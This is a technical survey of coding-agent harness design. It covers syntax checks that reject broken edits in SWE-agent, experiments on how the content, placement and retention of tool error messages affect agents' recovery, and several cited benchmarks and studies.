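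## Syntax checks that reject broken edits

SWE-agent runs a linter as soon as the agent edits a file. If the linter finds certain errors, the harness undoes the edit and returns an explanation, so the agent learns immediately of a mistake it might otherwise not notice for several steps.

### How the check works

Suppose the agent repairs line 19 of `primes.py` by line number. It adds the missing colon but types eight spaces before `for` instead of four. The harness writes the new line into the file and runs flake8, a Python linter, on the whole file. If flake8 prints nothing, the edit stays. If flake8 prints anything, the harness restores the old text and returns a message in three parts. For this edit, a shortened version would look roughly like this:

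```
Your proposed edit has introduced new syntax error(s).
- E999 IndentationError: unexpected indent

This is how your edit would have looked if applied
18:    primes = []
19:        for num in range(2, limit + 1):
20:        if is_prime(num):

This is the original code before your edit
18:    primes = []
19:    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
20:        if is_prime(num):
```

Flake8 can report many kinds of problem, including matters of style. Yang and colleagues selected eight error codes.

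| Code | Problem | Can Python still start the file? |
|---|---|---|
| E999 | Syntax error | No |
| E112, E113 | Missing or unexpected indentation | No |
| F831 | Two arguments of a function have the same name | No |
| E902 | Flake8 can't read the file | Depends on the cause |
| F821, F822 | Undefined name | Yes |
| E111 | Indentation is not a multiple of four | Yes |

Princeton NLP, the research group behind SWE-agent, says in its documentation that the rule blocks edits that aren't syntactically correct, but the list also covers some syntactically valid code. Python runs a file with an undefined name until it reaches the line that uses the name. Code E111, as defined in the list of flake8 errors in shaowei-su's *Medusa* (2019), concerns only the width of the indentation, and Python accepts two spaces as well as four.

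### The ablation and the failed-edit loops

The resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite was 18.0% with the check and 15.0% without it. This gap is about one standard error, so it is only weak evidence that the check helps.

Yang and colleagues also base their argument on runs in which models edited the same few lines over and over, usually after an edit that had introduced a syntax error, such as an extra parenthesis. In GPT-4o's classification of the unresolved runs, 23.4%, or about 58, failed because of repeated unsuccessful edits like these.

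Because the check was on in all of those runs, the 23.4% is how often GPT-4 Turbo got stuck despite it. Yang and colleagues give no matching figure for runs without the check, so it is unclear whether the check made loops rarer or turned some of them into a series of rejected edits. The labels are also rough, since the researchers checked them against only 15 hand-labelled runs.

### The argument for rejecting edits

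The case for the check rests on four premises:

- Agents introduce syntax errors often enough to matter.
- An error that stays in the file misleads later edits.
- Undoing the edit returns the agent to a known state.
- The agent can use the message to write a better edit.

GPT-4 Turbo certainly introduced errors. The check rejected at least one edit in slightly more than half of the model's runs on the full benchmark, and those runs had a median of three rejections and a maximum of 33. Of the 286 runs that resolved their task, 113 (39.5%, although the paper prints 31.5%) included a rejection. Some of the rejected edits may have been legal Python, because the check's list of errors is broad.

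Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *EviACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system with a "compile gate", which rejects patches that fail a syntax or build check. On SWE-bench Lite, the gate rejected an average of 2.66 patches per task from GPT-4o and 0.8 from Claude Opus 5.5. It also rejects patches that are malformed or don't fit the file, so syntax errors account for only some of these rejections.

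If an edit leaves an error in the file, the agent may copy the broken text into its next edit. Every test that imports the file will fail because of that error, so the agent can't tell whether its repair works. But Python itself reports a syntax error, with the file and line, as soon as anything runs or imports the file. From about the fifth step of a run, SWE-agent's two most common actions were editing a file and running Python, so even without the check, the agent would have seen many errors one step later. The check should help most when an agent makes several edits before running anything, or when the error is an undefined name on a line that the tests don't reach.

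Undoing an edit restores the file, but the rejected version stays in the agent's prompt. Yang and colleagues found that when the rejection message left out the original code, agents sometimes wrote their next edit as if the rejected text were in the file, because it was more recent. Rejecting an edit also discards the parts that were right. An agent that writes 60 lines with one wrong indent has to write all 60 again, but if the harness kept the edit, the agent would only have to correct one line. The check also runs only on the `edit` command, so it misses changes that SWE-agent's agents make through the shell.

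The evidence that agents can use the message is mixed. Across all tasks, 810 of 1,365 series of rejected edits (59%) ended in an accepted edit, after an average of 2.2 rejections. The other 555 ended in some other action. Some of these reflect sensible behaviour, because an agent that stops to read the rest of the function counts as having failed to recover. But these series averaged 5.59 rejections, so many of the agents kept trying for a long time before they stopped.

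Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of the error message. Agents could misdiagnose the mistake when the message omitted the type of error, and they repeated the same command more often when it omitted the view of the attempted edit. The paper gives no numbers for either effect.

*Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports a more formal test, using a system in which GPT-5.4-mini writes mathematical optimisation models and a compiler checks them. When the researchers removed all the system's aids, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, and most of the failures were compilation errors. Giving the model the line number of a syntax error made almost no difference, but explaining what was wrong and how to fix it helped markedly. When a harness rejects an edit, the agent's recovery therefore depends heavily on how well the linter explains the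 error.

### Changes that need two edits

The check can also reject one step of a correct change because the code is temporarily broken. In the earlier example, flake8 reported an undefined name because the edit dropped a parameter that the function still used. Even when the parameter is meant to go, the agent has to remove its uses first. An `edit` command replaces one continuous range of lines, so the agent can't change the top and bottom of a long function together without rewriting everything in between.

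Imports are a more common example. If an agent adds a call to `os.path.join` before it adds `import os`, the check rejects the edit. Adding the import first works, but only because Yang and colleagues left unused imports off their list of errors. If the check also rejected unused imports, neither order would work.

Other changes can't be split into separate edits in any order. If an agent adds `try:` in one edit and plans to add the matching `except` in the next, the check always rejects the first edit, so the agent has to replace the whole block at once. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest weighing the common errors such a restriction prevents against the useful ways of working it obstructs. The compile gate avoids most of the problem by testing a complete patch, which can contain several changes far apart in the code.

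### Files that were already broken

Yang and colleagues assume that the code is well-formed before the agent edits it, and say they verified this for their benchmark. The check they describe undoes an edit whenever flake8 reports one of the selected errors, whether or not the edit caused that error.

The missing colon in `primes.py` breaks that assumption. The agent can still repair line 19, because flake8 finds no errors once that line is correct. But if the agent first rewords a comment at the top of the file, the harness will undo that edit and report the missing colon as a new error. If the file had two syntax errors far apart, the agent couldn't fix them one at a time, because the harness would reject each repair while the other error remained. It would have to replace everything from one error to the other in a single edit, or use the shell.

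Working code can cause the same deadlock. Flake8 reports E111 throughout a file that uses two-space indentation. It also reports `unicode`, which exists only in Python 2, as an undefined name, even if the program never runs that line under Python 3.

A harness can avoid most rejections caused by existing errors by running the linter before the edit as well as after, and rejecting the edit only if it adds an error. Old errors can still look new in this comparison. An edit that adds lines changes the line numbers of any errors below it, and because a parser tends to stop at the first syntax error, fixing that error can expose other existing ones.

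### Languages without a linter

Flake8 handles only Python, and SWE-agent's command documentation describes a check only for Python files. The lack of a check in other languages did no visible harm in HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.7% of the tasks in Python, 89.7% in JavaScript and 87.9% in Java. But each task involves a single short file, in which a broken edit is easy to find, so the result may not apply to large projects.

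Adding a linter for another language may not be enough to make an agent fix its syntax errors. JeffKatzy, a contributor to the open-source coding agent OpenHands, reported that Aider's linter worked well with Python while connecting it to the agent. In a Ruby test, the linter detected a function missing its closing `end`, but the agent wrote the same faulty code again after receiving a notice of the error. Rewording the notice didn't help. This example is weak evidence about natural mistakes, however, because the agent's notes show that it had intended to write a syntax error.

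### Code that parses but is wrong

A syntax check can't detect an edit that replaces the wrong lines with valid code, or a repair based on a misunderstanding of the bug. These make up most failures once a harness filters out broken code. Meng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs of their system with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none ended in a patch that was malformed or didn't compile. In 45% of the runs, the system missed the relevant code, and in 39% it found the right code but made the wrong change.

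The tests that follow a syntax check also miss some errors. Meng and colleagues examined 100 patches that passed the full test suite. They judged 78 correct and 12 too narrow, for example because a patch hard-coded the behaviour that the tests checked for, and could not decide about the other 10.

### Rejecting compared with warning

Other harnesses keep the edit and report the errors. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* runs a linter after every edit to a Python file and adds any syntax errors, undefined names or unused imports to the tool result. Aider also lints after every edit. According to Aider's *Linting code for LLMs with tree-sitter* (2024), it fixes the errors automatically, using a parser to pick out the relevant code, but its documentation page *Supported languages* describes it as offering to fix them.

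Warnings can also come from a language server, the kind of program that supplies the red underlining in a code editor. OpenOxide's *LSP Diagnostics* lists three difficulties with using one:

- **Timing.** The server analyses code in the background, so a harness that asks too early may get a report on the file as it was before the edit.
- **Filtering.** Many of the server's reports don't call for any action.
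- **Formatting.** The harness has to present the reports in a form that the model can use.

Warnings handle the hard cases better than rejections because they let an agent leave a file broken between two edits, repair old errors one at a time, and correct a single line of a long edit. Warnings also suit checks that cover more than one file. If an agent adds a required argument to a function, a language server may flag every call to that function in the project. A harness that rejected edits for such errors would block the change, because the agent usually has to update the calls in separate edits.

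The disadvantage of a warning is that an agent can ignore it. Agents often ignored warnings in the earlier experiments with changed files and wrong counts, where correcting the prompt or withholding the number worked much better.

Meng and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on enforcement in code repair. Their system has three checks: one limits the agent to the code that a failing test points to, another is the compile gate, and the third requires tests for the reported bug to pass before the full test suite runs. They ran several versions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. In the advisory version, the agent received the results of all three checks but could proceed regardless. The resolve rates for each check alone and for no checks can be calculated from the gains they report.

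| Version | Resolved |
|---|---|
| No checks | 68.3% |
| Code search only, enforced | 70.3% |
| Compile gate only, enforced | 75.5% |
| Bug tests only, enforced | 75.1% |
| All three, advisory | 72.7% |
| All three, enforced | 81.0% |

Enforcing the checks added 8.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 11.1) and cost less, about 1 cent per task instead of 3.4 cents. The compile gate alone added 7.2 points, more than twice the apparent effect of SWE-agent's linter, and did so with a much stronger model. It also scored 2.8 points higher than all three checks used as advice, although that gap could be chance.

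These results don't show whether a harness should reject single edits. The 8.3-point gain is for all three checks together, and the compile gate may account for little of it. The gate also tests a finished patch against a clean copy of the code, so it doesn't obstruct work in progress as SWE-agent's check can. The advisory version let patches that didn't compile go on to the tests, whereas a tool like Aider tries to fix the errors first. No published experiment appears to use the same linter to compare rejecting single edits with only warning about them.

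In the project's README, SWE-agent's developers now recommend the simpler mini-SWE-agent for general use, according to Starlog. It gives the model only a shell, with no `edit` command or built-in linter. The recommendation reflects a preference for a simpler program, not a judgement about linting. When Meng and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it resolved 66.3% of SWE-bench Lite, close to the 68.3% that their own system resolved without checks. A strong model can therefore do well without an automatic syntax check, but the gain from the compile gate suggests that it can still benefit from one.

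## What an error message says

When a harness catches a failed action, it can tell the model only that something failed, or it can also give the cause and what the agent may do next. The effect of this extra detail on the recovery rate ranged from none in some experiments to more than 80 percentage points in others.

### One failed edit in four messages

Take the failed edit to `primes.py`, in which the agent quoted line 19 with eight spaces before `for` instead of four. The shortest message is a bare code:

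```
EDIT_FAILED
```

An agent that receives only an error code learns that its edit failed, but not why. The same code could mean that the file is missing, that permission was denied, or that the text to be replaced appears nowhere in the file or appears twice, and each of these needs a different response. The agent can rule out some of these causes from its prompt. For example, if the prompt shows that the agent has just viewed the file, the file probably exists.

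A harness written in Python might instead pass on the raw exception:

```
  File "edit_tool.py", line 41, in apply_edit
    start = content.index(old_str)
ValueError: substring not found
```

A model that knows Python can infer that the tool opened the file, searched for the quotation and didn't find it. It still has to work out how the quotation differs from the file. Most of the message concerns the tool's own code, which the agent can't change.

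The third version names the cause:

```
old_str not found in primes.py. The file is unchanged.
Closest match: line 19, which starts with 4 spaces. old_str starts with 8.
```

The agent can now correct the quotation without viewing the file again. It can also rely on a second attempt starting from the same state.

The fourth version adds the permitted next steps:

```
Call str_replace again with the text of line 19,
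or call view to see the current file.
```

These lines add little here, because the correction already follows from the cause. They would matter more if the cause alone didn't show what the agent could do, as with an expired login. The message Anthropic recommends for this failure falls between the second and third versions, since it identifies the quotation as the problem but doesn't show the difference.

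### Listing the valid alternatives

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared messages of this kind in 50 small text-adventure games, each with three rooms and a goal that took two steps to reach. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and could write another, up to four plans in total.

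Feedback took four forms. One was the plain error, such as "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." Another gave the position and text of the rejected command. The other two also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, one in prose and one in JSON, a format with named fields. The table separates games won with the first plan, before any feedback, from games won later.

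| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: first plan | Later plans | Llama 3.1 8B: first plan | Later plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Position and rejected command | 11 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| The same with alternatives, in prose | 9 | 26 | 6 | 23 |
| The same with alternatives, in JSON | 9 | 27 | 7 | 22 |

The paper's headline result for the Qwen model is a rise from 14 wins in 50 games with the plain error to 36 in 50 with the full JSON message, a gain of 44 percentage points (95% interval 28 to 60). Leaving out the games the model won with its first plan gives a better measure of recovery. It won 6 of the remaining 42 games with the plain error and 27 of the remaining 41 with the full JSON message.

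Nearly all of the gain came from the list of alternatives. Knowing which command had failed barely helped, and agents won about as many games with JSON messages as with prose. Extra attempts didn't make up for the missing information. On a subset of 15 games, the Qwen model won four with the plain error whether it could write four plans or eight. These runs always used the model's most likely output, which encourages repetition, but the gap remained when Ray and Goyal added some randomness.

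However, a list of valid commands can also reveal the correct move. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The list included "take spork from type 4 chest", which the model then used to win. In a game that takes two steps, a list of 12 commands can contain most of the solution. Few coding tools could offer a similar list, because nobody can list every correct repair for a failing test. But a tool can list the valid values of an option or the files in a folder, so the result is most relevant to errors that such lists can help fix.

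*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts recovery advice in the instructions at the start of the conversation and leaves the error messages unchanged. The instructions combine general rules, such as retrying a failed tool at least once, with a list of substitute tools and statistics on how often agents recovered from each error. These instructions raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.1% to 36.9% on 402 customer-service tasks with injected faults.

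The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the advice. In a separate comparison on a larger set of tasks, the rules and the tool list together added 10.5 points, while the statistics alone added 1.7. Chen and colleagues did not test the rules without the list. The list may account for much of the gain, as it seemed to in *Outcome Monitors*, where a warning helped mainly when it included the tools the agent could use.

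### Raw database errors and plain retries

*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from more helpful error messages. The system it tested turns questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases. The harness checks each query against the live database and briefly runs it to see whether it returns anything. If a query fails, a program compares it with the database's schema (the list of record types, relationships and properties), and a model turns any mismatch into a hint.

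Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, worked on 2,471 questions and produced 1,917 queries that needed correction. Prokopiou and colleagues repeated these corrections with the database's raw error in place of the hint, substituting a newer Gemini model for two that Google had retired. The corrected query returned exactly the right result in 19.9% of cases with the raw error and 20.9% with the hint. The hint's advantage depended on a scoring rule that gave full marks to any non-empty result when the right result was empty. Without those cases, corrections made with the raw error scored slightly higher.

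In both versions, the model had the schema and its earlier failed queries, so the hint gave it little new information. One model used the function `YEAR()`, which exists in SQL but not in Cypher. Once the database rejected the function, a model that could write Cypher needed no hint to find the equivalent.

Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from detecting the failure and retrying. Their system recovered from about 92% of failures, but they count any non-empty result as a recovery, and only about a fifth of the corrected queries returned exactly the right result. A language model judged 83% of the recovered results at least partly valid, though it was more lenient than a human checker.

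They also didn't test a retry without any error text, so they can't tell how much the raw error contributed. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) includes such a comparison. Its agents wrote programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. When a program failed and the agent saw the diagnostics, the retry gave the exact answer in 14 of 20 runs (70%), compared with 10 of 15 (67%) for a fresh attempt without the diagnostics. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 30 points either way, so the diagnostics may have been useless or quite valuable.

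A message can also slow recovery by reporting only the first of several errors. *CYGNET* (2026), which describes a checker for Cypher queries, found several distinct problems in 11% of broken queries. Reporting them all at once halves the correction rounds those queries need. For the other 89%, the full list of errors mostly repeated the same problem in different words.

### Faults inside and outside the agent's call

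*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested message content on more recent models, and its results help explain why the other experiments disagree. Xu and Wu took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of simulated tools, and made one call fail in each of 168 scenarios. They then resumed the agent from the same saved state with each of six error texts. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, attempted every combination of scenario and error text three times, for 15,120 trials.

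Four of the seven types of failure are faults in the agent's own call: a value in the wrong format, a missing argument, the wrong tool, or an identifier that doesn't exist. The other three are an expired login, a missing permission and a rate limit, which the agent can't detect by rereading its call.

The table gives the average share of trials in which the agent recovered and completed that part of the task. All the error messages except "Operation failed." include the cause. For the three outside faults, the first wording of the correct step is less specific, such as "Please re-authorize to continue," while the second names the tool to call, such as "Call ticket_login first." The messages in the last column add a step the agent cannot take, such as running a terminal command.

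| Fault | "Operation failed." | Cause alone | Correct step, first wording | Correct step, second wording | Impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own call (four types) | 80–98% | 79–98% | 82–97% | 81–97% | 81–98% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% | 8% |

The wording of the error message had a large effect on recovery when the cause was outside the tool call. It hardly mattered when the mistake was in the call itself, because these models could find the mistake once they knew that the call had failed.

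Surprisingly, agents that hit a rate limit recovered much more often after "Operation failed." than after learning the cause, probably because they repeated the call after the vague message. In this simulation, the repeated call always succeeded at once. The agents had no clock and no way to wait, so ending the turn after learning about the limit was reasonable. On a real service, an immediate repeat could hit the limit again. The 88% shows that an explicit instruction gets agents to call again, but it is weaker evidence that they can handle a real rate limit.

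The missing-permission scenario has a similar weakness. Logging in again restored the permission, but the agent had no reason to expect that, because in a company's systems a new login usually doesn't change what a user is allowed to do.

The distinction between the two groups also fits most of the other results. In the Cypher experiment, the faults were in the agent's query, and the agent could see the schema. In the text games, the mistake was also in the agent's plan, but the model couldn't easily work out which commands the game accepted. Detail therefore helps when it supplies something the agent needs and can't infer from its prompt. A message that only locates the fault may not supply that, as in the earlier experiment with mathematical models, where line numbers barely helped.

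What an agent can infer depends on the model as well as the prompt. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) collected 14,008 refused tool calls, nearly all from small open models that they ran on a single laptop. In one case, a model called a tool for recommending database changes and got an error listing three fields as missing. The call contained all three values, but one was under the wrong name, one was in the wrong field and one had the wrong structure. The model sent a call with the same faults four times.

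Bozoğlan and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that refusals fail because they contain too little information. But the message named the missing fields without pointing out that their values were already in the call, and they didn't test a message that pointed this out. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests another reason for the repetition: small models tend to copy a failed call that remains in their prompt, whatever the error message.

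### Error fields for the harness

The harness can handle some failures without involving the model, for example by waiting and retrying a call after a rate limit. To do so, it needs to identify the failure from typed fields, which have fixed meanings that software can read without interpreting prose. MCP's `isError` flag is one such field.

In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) checked how much software can learn from such fields by causing 21 failures on ten public MCP servers. Most came from calling tools that didn't exist or sending arguments of the wrong type.

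| What the result reveals | From typed fields | With the message text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general kind of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| The tool, argument or credential at fault | 0 | 18 |
| A complete repair | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

In three cases, the text described a failure but the flag did not mark one. A harness that checked only the flag would have treated these calls as successful, although a model could notice the problem in the text.

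The zeros for a complete repair partly reflect a high standard, since the result had to supply everything needed for a corrected call, including any replacement value. Mehan also avoided causing rate limits or timeouts on other people's servers, the failures where information about repeating a call matters most. Nearly all the failures he studied were faults in the request itself, and in Xu and Wu's experiment the wording of the error message made little difference for such faults. The missing fields are therefore a bigger problem for the harness than for a capable model.

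Mehan also tested whether a typed cause would help a model choose the right kind of response. Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly in 42 of 105 decisions when given only the original result, and in 39 when also given a code for the cause. When the recommended action was included, it chose correctly in 95 decisions with JSON and in all 105 with prose. A much smaller Qwen model also improved, but far less. Since the recommended action was the answer, this part of the test mainly measured whether the models followed instructions. Like Ray and Goyal, Mehan found no benefit from just putting an error into a structured form.

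### Error templates

A harness can add advice to errors from tools that its developer doesn't control. Bui's *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a coding agent, OpenDev, whose harness sorts errors into six categories and has a recovery template for each. The harness adds the advice when the agent is about to choose its next action. It gives at most three reminders, so that it doesn't keep prompting the agent about a problem the agent can't solve. Bui presents these choices as lessons from building the system, which don't show how much the templates improve recovery.

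*A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) applies the same approach to failed database queries, with more than 15 categories. For most of them, the model receives a short repair instruction along with its earlier failed attempts. If the query names a table or column that doesn't exist, the harness also retrieves more of the database's schema. This gives the model the information it lacked when it wrote the query, which an instruction such as "use a valid column name" would not.

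Templates are easy to maintain, but they can only be as specific as their error categories. For example, when an agent tries to open a missing file, a standard suggestion to list the directory will help if the agent mistyped the name, but not if an earlier step failed to create the file.

### Wrong and impossible advice

Advice can also make recovery worse. In Xu and Wu's expired-login scenarios, adding a terminal command to an error message that stated the cause cut recovery from 82% to 45%, although the agents had a login tool that would have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, while GPT-5.5's fell by only 18 percentage points. In most of GPT-6 Astra's failed trials, its final message left the repair to the user.

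Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally. This fits OpenAI's guidance that Astra may stop to check with the user while there is still work to do. But all five models come from one company, and in at least one test, the agent received a command for logging in to a Reddit tool after a call to a ticket service failed. An agent could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the setup and ask for help.

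The wording came from a real server, and advice of this kind is common. Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers, using AI agents to label them. Of the 949 messages that recommended a next step, about half recommended one that was right only for some callers. For credential errors, 62 of 67 recommended steps required a terminal, a configuration change or a web page. Such steps help a developer or a coding agent with a shell, but not an agent that can only call the server's tools. In 12 of those 62 cases, the server had a tool that could have made the repair.

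Naming that tool in the message is the simplest remedy, because every caller can use it. An agent's developer usually can't rewrite another company's messages, but can remove the advice before the model reads it. Xu and Wu had their smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, delete every sentence that recommended a next step, and recovery from expired logins returned to 82%. The same filter would do harm for rate-limit and missing-permission errors, where agents rarely recovered without advice.

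Advice that named the wrong tool did much less damage. With an expired login, agents recovered in 81% of trials even when the message recommended an irrelevant call, such as closing a ticket. The expired login would probably have blocked that call too. If similar advice sent an agent to a tool that worked, the agent could change something the user wanted to keep.

Separate messages can also contradict each other. In Bozoğlan and colleagues' system, the tool for presenting an answer required a field called `presentation`. When a model put this field in a call to the reporting tool, it received an error message with an instruction to remove the field. An agent that followed the instruction literally would discard part of its answer, because the field belonged in the other tool's call. The developers changed the message to name the tool that needed the field.

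A message that describes a permanent failure as temporary can lead an agent to repeat calls that cannot succeed. Suppose a service has revoked an agent's access token but returns "Temporarily unavailable, please try again." The agent has good reason to keep trying, and the user won't learn that the token needs replacing. Describing a temporary failure as permanent can lead an agent to abandon a task that one more call would have completed. None of these experiments tested mislabeled failures like these, but the rate-limit results show that a few words can strongly affect whether an agent tries again.

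Even a correct label doesn't make a retry safe. Chen and colleagues' advice to retry at least once works in their simulation because a call that returns an error never takes effect. For a timeout like the one in the earlier flight-booking example, the message should describe the uncertainty and name a way to resolve it:

```
No reply after 30 seconds. The booking may have gone through.
Call list_bookings before trying again.
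```

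## Where the error message appears and whether the failed attempt stays in view

An agent can respond badly even to a clear error message. Besides the message's wording, the harness determines which part of the prompt it goes in, who seems to have written it, and whether the failed call stays next to it. Several experiments have kept the wording fixed and changed only these other factors.

### Five ways to deliver one error

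A chat model's prompt is a series of messages, each labelled with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's requests, assistant for the model's earlier output, and tool for the results of tool calls. An error from a failed call normally appears in a tool message.

Woo and colleagues distinguish four dimensions of delivery:

- Placement: the error stays in the tool message, or a note in a user message restates it.
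- Guidance: the harness adds nothing, or adds a sentence about what to do next.
- History: the failed call and its result stay in the prompt, or the note replaces them.
- Turn structure: the note extends an existing message, or opens a new user message after the failure.

They compare five combinations.

| Form | Failed call and its result | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
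| C1 | Kept | Guidance, at the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance, at the end of the user's earlier message |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance, in a new user message |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance, in a new user message |

Suppose an agent looks up a parcel while the tracking service is briefly down. Under C0, it sees its call and the error. Under C3, it also sees a new user message, marked as a note from the tool runtime, which repeats the call, its arguments and the error. The note also includes guidance, which in this case is that the failure is temporary and the same call should now work. For an error the agent can fix, the guidance is to change the value identified in the error, and for an unrecoverable error, it is to tell the user what happened.

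Since the guidance states the right action, a high score partly reflects how well the model follows instructions. Comparing C2, C3 and C4 avoids this problem because all three use exactly the same note. Woo and colleagues also ran the models without randomness, so chance variation between runs can't explain a difference between forms.

### Moving the error out of the tool message

The first study used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools, such as flight status and parcel tracking. Each scenario had three versions, with a temporary, a fixable or an unrecoverable error. The table shows how often six open models took the right next action, out of 60 conversations per cell. "Moved" means a note in the user's message replaced the failed call and its result.

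| Model | Repeated after a temporary error: C0 | C1 | C2 | Stopped after an unrecoverable error: C0 | Moved, no guidance | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
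| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the error appeared in the tool message, five of the six models retried a temporarily failed call at most 37% of the time. Reporting a brief outage instead of retrying is defensible, but one more call might have completed the task. When the conversations continued for up to five turns, Qwen3-8B completed none of the temporary-error tasks under C0 and 92% of them under C2.

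After a temporary error, guidance in the tool message was enough for the two newest Qwen models but had little effect on the others. When the error was fixable, though, guidance in the tool message raised Qwen3-8B's rate of correct repairs from 2% to 100%, so that model didn't simply ignore text in tool messages.

Moving the error without adding guidance also made nearly every model retry a call that had failed temporarily. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B also called a tool again after many unrecoverable errors. The move seems to have made these two models more likely to call a tool after any kind of error, and they distinguished temporary errors from unrecoverable ones only when given the guidance.

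Two 32B Qwen models showed the same pattern. Qwen3-32B repeated the call in 32% of cases under C0, 55% under C1 and 100% under C2.

### Why Llama models kept calling

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and nearly always called the tool again, even when the call could not succeed. Under C2, it repeated the call until the five-turn limit in 55 of 60 conversations with an unrecoverable error. Stronger wording made no difference, and the model never stopped even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again."

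Changing the structure of the conversation worked. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the prompt and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. It also stopped in 58 of 60 cases when the prompt contained three failed calls that the model had made.

This result led to C3, which the second study tested with new scenarios on 13 open models of 3B to 70B parameters. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors under C0, 2% under C2 and 100% under C3. Removing the failed call in C2 broke a behaviour that worked without any intervention. Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases under C3 but in none under C2 or C4. C4 also adds a new user message, so the message alone was not enough, and the failed call had to stay in the context too. The experiments don't show what inside the model causes this.

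Averages across models hide most of the effect. C3 beat C2 by 3.9 percentage points among the seven smaller models and 5.3 among the six larger ones. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B from the first group and Llama-3.3-70B from the second changed those differences to −0.1 and −0.2. By the study's test, which allowed a gap of up to 5 points between C4 and C3, removing the failed call made no practical difference. But a 98-point drop in one of the 21 combinations of seven models and three error types lowers the average by only 4.7 points.

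C3 was not the best form for every model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.8 points lower with C3 than with C2, and Llama-3.1-8B retried calls that had failed temporarily in 82% of cases instead of 100%.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in six real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose correctly in about 21% of cases under C0, 51% under C2 and 56% under C3, and Qwen3.6-27B in about 23%, 46% and 58%. The notes with guidance clearly helped, but the evidence for keeping the failed call is weaker. The difference between C2 and C3 was larger than chance would explain only for the 27B model, and that difference shrank to 6.7 points, within the range of chance, when the researchers stopped crediting replies that mixed the right call with others.

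### Tests on benchmarks and a coding agent

In the first two studies, the researchers knew the location and type of each error. For the third, they built C3 into an inference engine (the program that runs the model), where it had to detect errors from flags and text. C3 adds the note only for the agent's next decision. In later requests, the failure appears in its original form.

The table shows the share of runs that each model passed on the simplest level of ToolMaze. Three of the models have 7B to 8B parameters, and the other two have 32B and 70B.

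| Fault | Smaller models, C0 | With the C3 layer | Larger models, C0 | With the C3 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Temporary error | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent error | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

Across both error types, the layer added 14.2 points for the smaller models (95% interval 10.0 to 18.3) and 10.5 for the larger ones (4.0 to 17.0). A pass after a permanent error means the agent stopped, not that it completed the task.

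The gains could have been larger, because the engine's rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's error messages. They gave wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. In another version, the harness had the exact type of every fault and added the guidance to the tool message. This version scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than the layer, even though the earlier studies had found the tool message to be the weaker place for guidance. Having the exact fault type therefore seems to have helped more than the better placement. A harness often has this information, since it runs the tools, but Woo and colleagues didn't test it together with C3.

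On Loud/Quiet, the layer had no measurable effect (scores changed by −1.1 and +0.5 points). Guidance based on the exact type of fault didn't help there either. The benchmark scores the final state of a task with many steps, and the agents already scored close to 80% without help, so one better decision may rarely change the result. The layer also gives no guidance for a missing tool, which is one of the benchmark's three visible faults.

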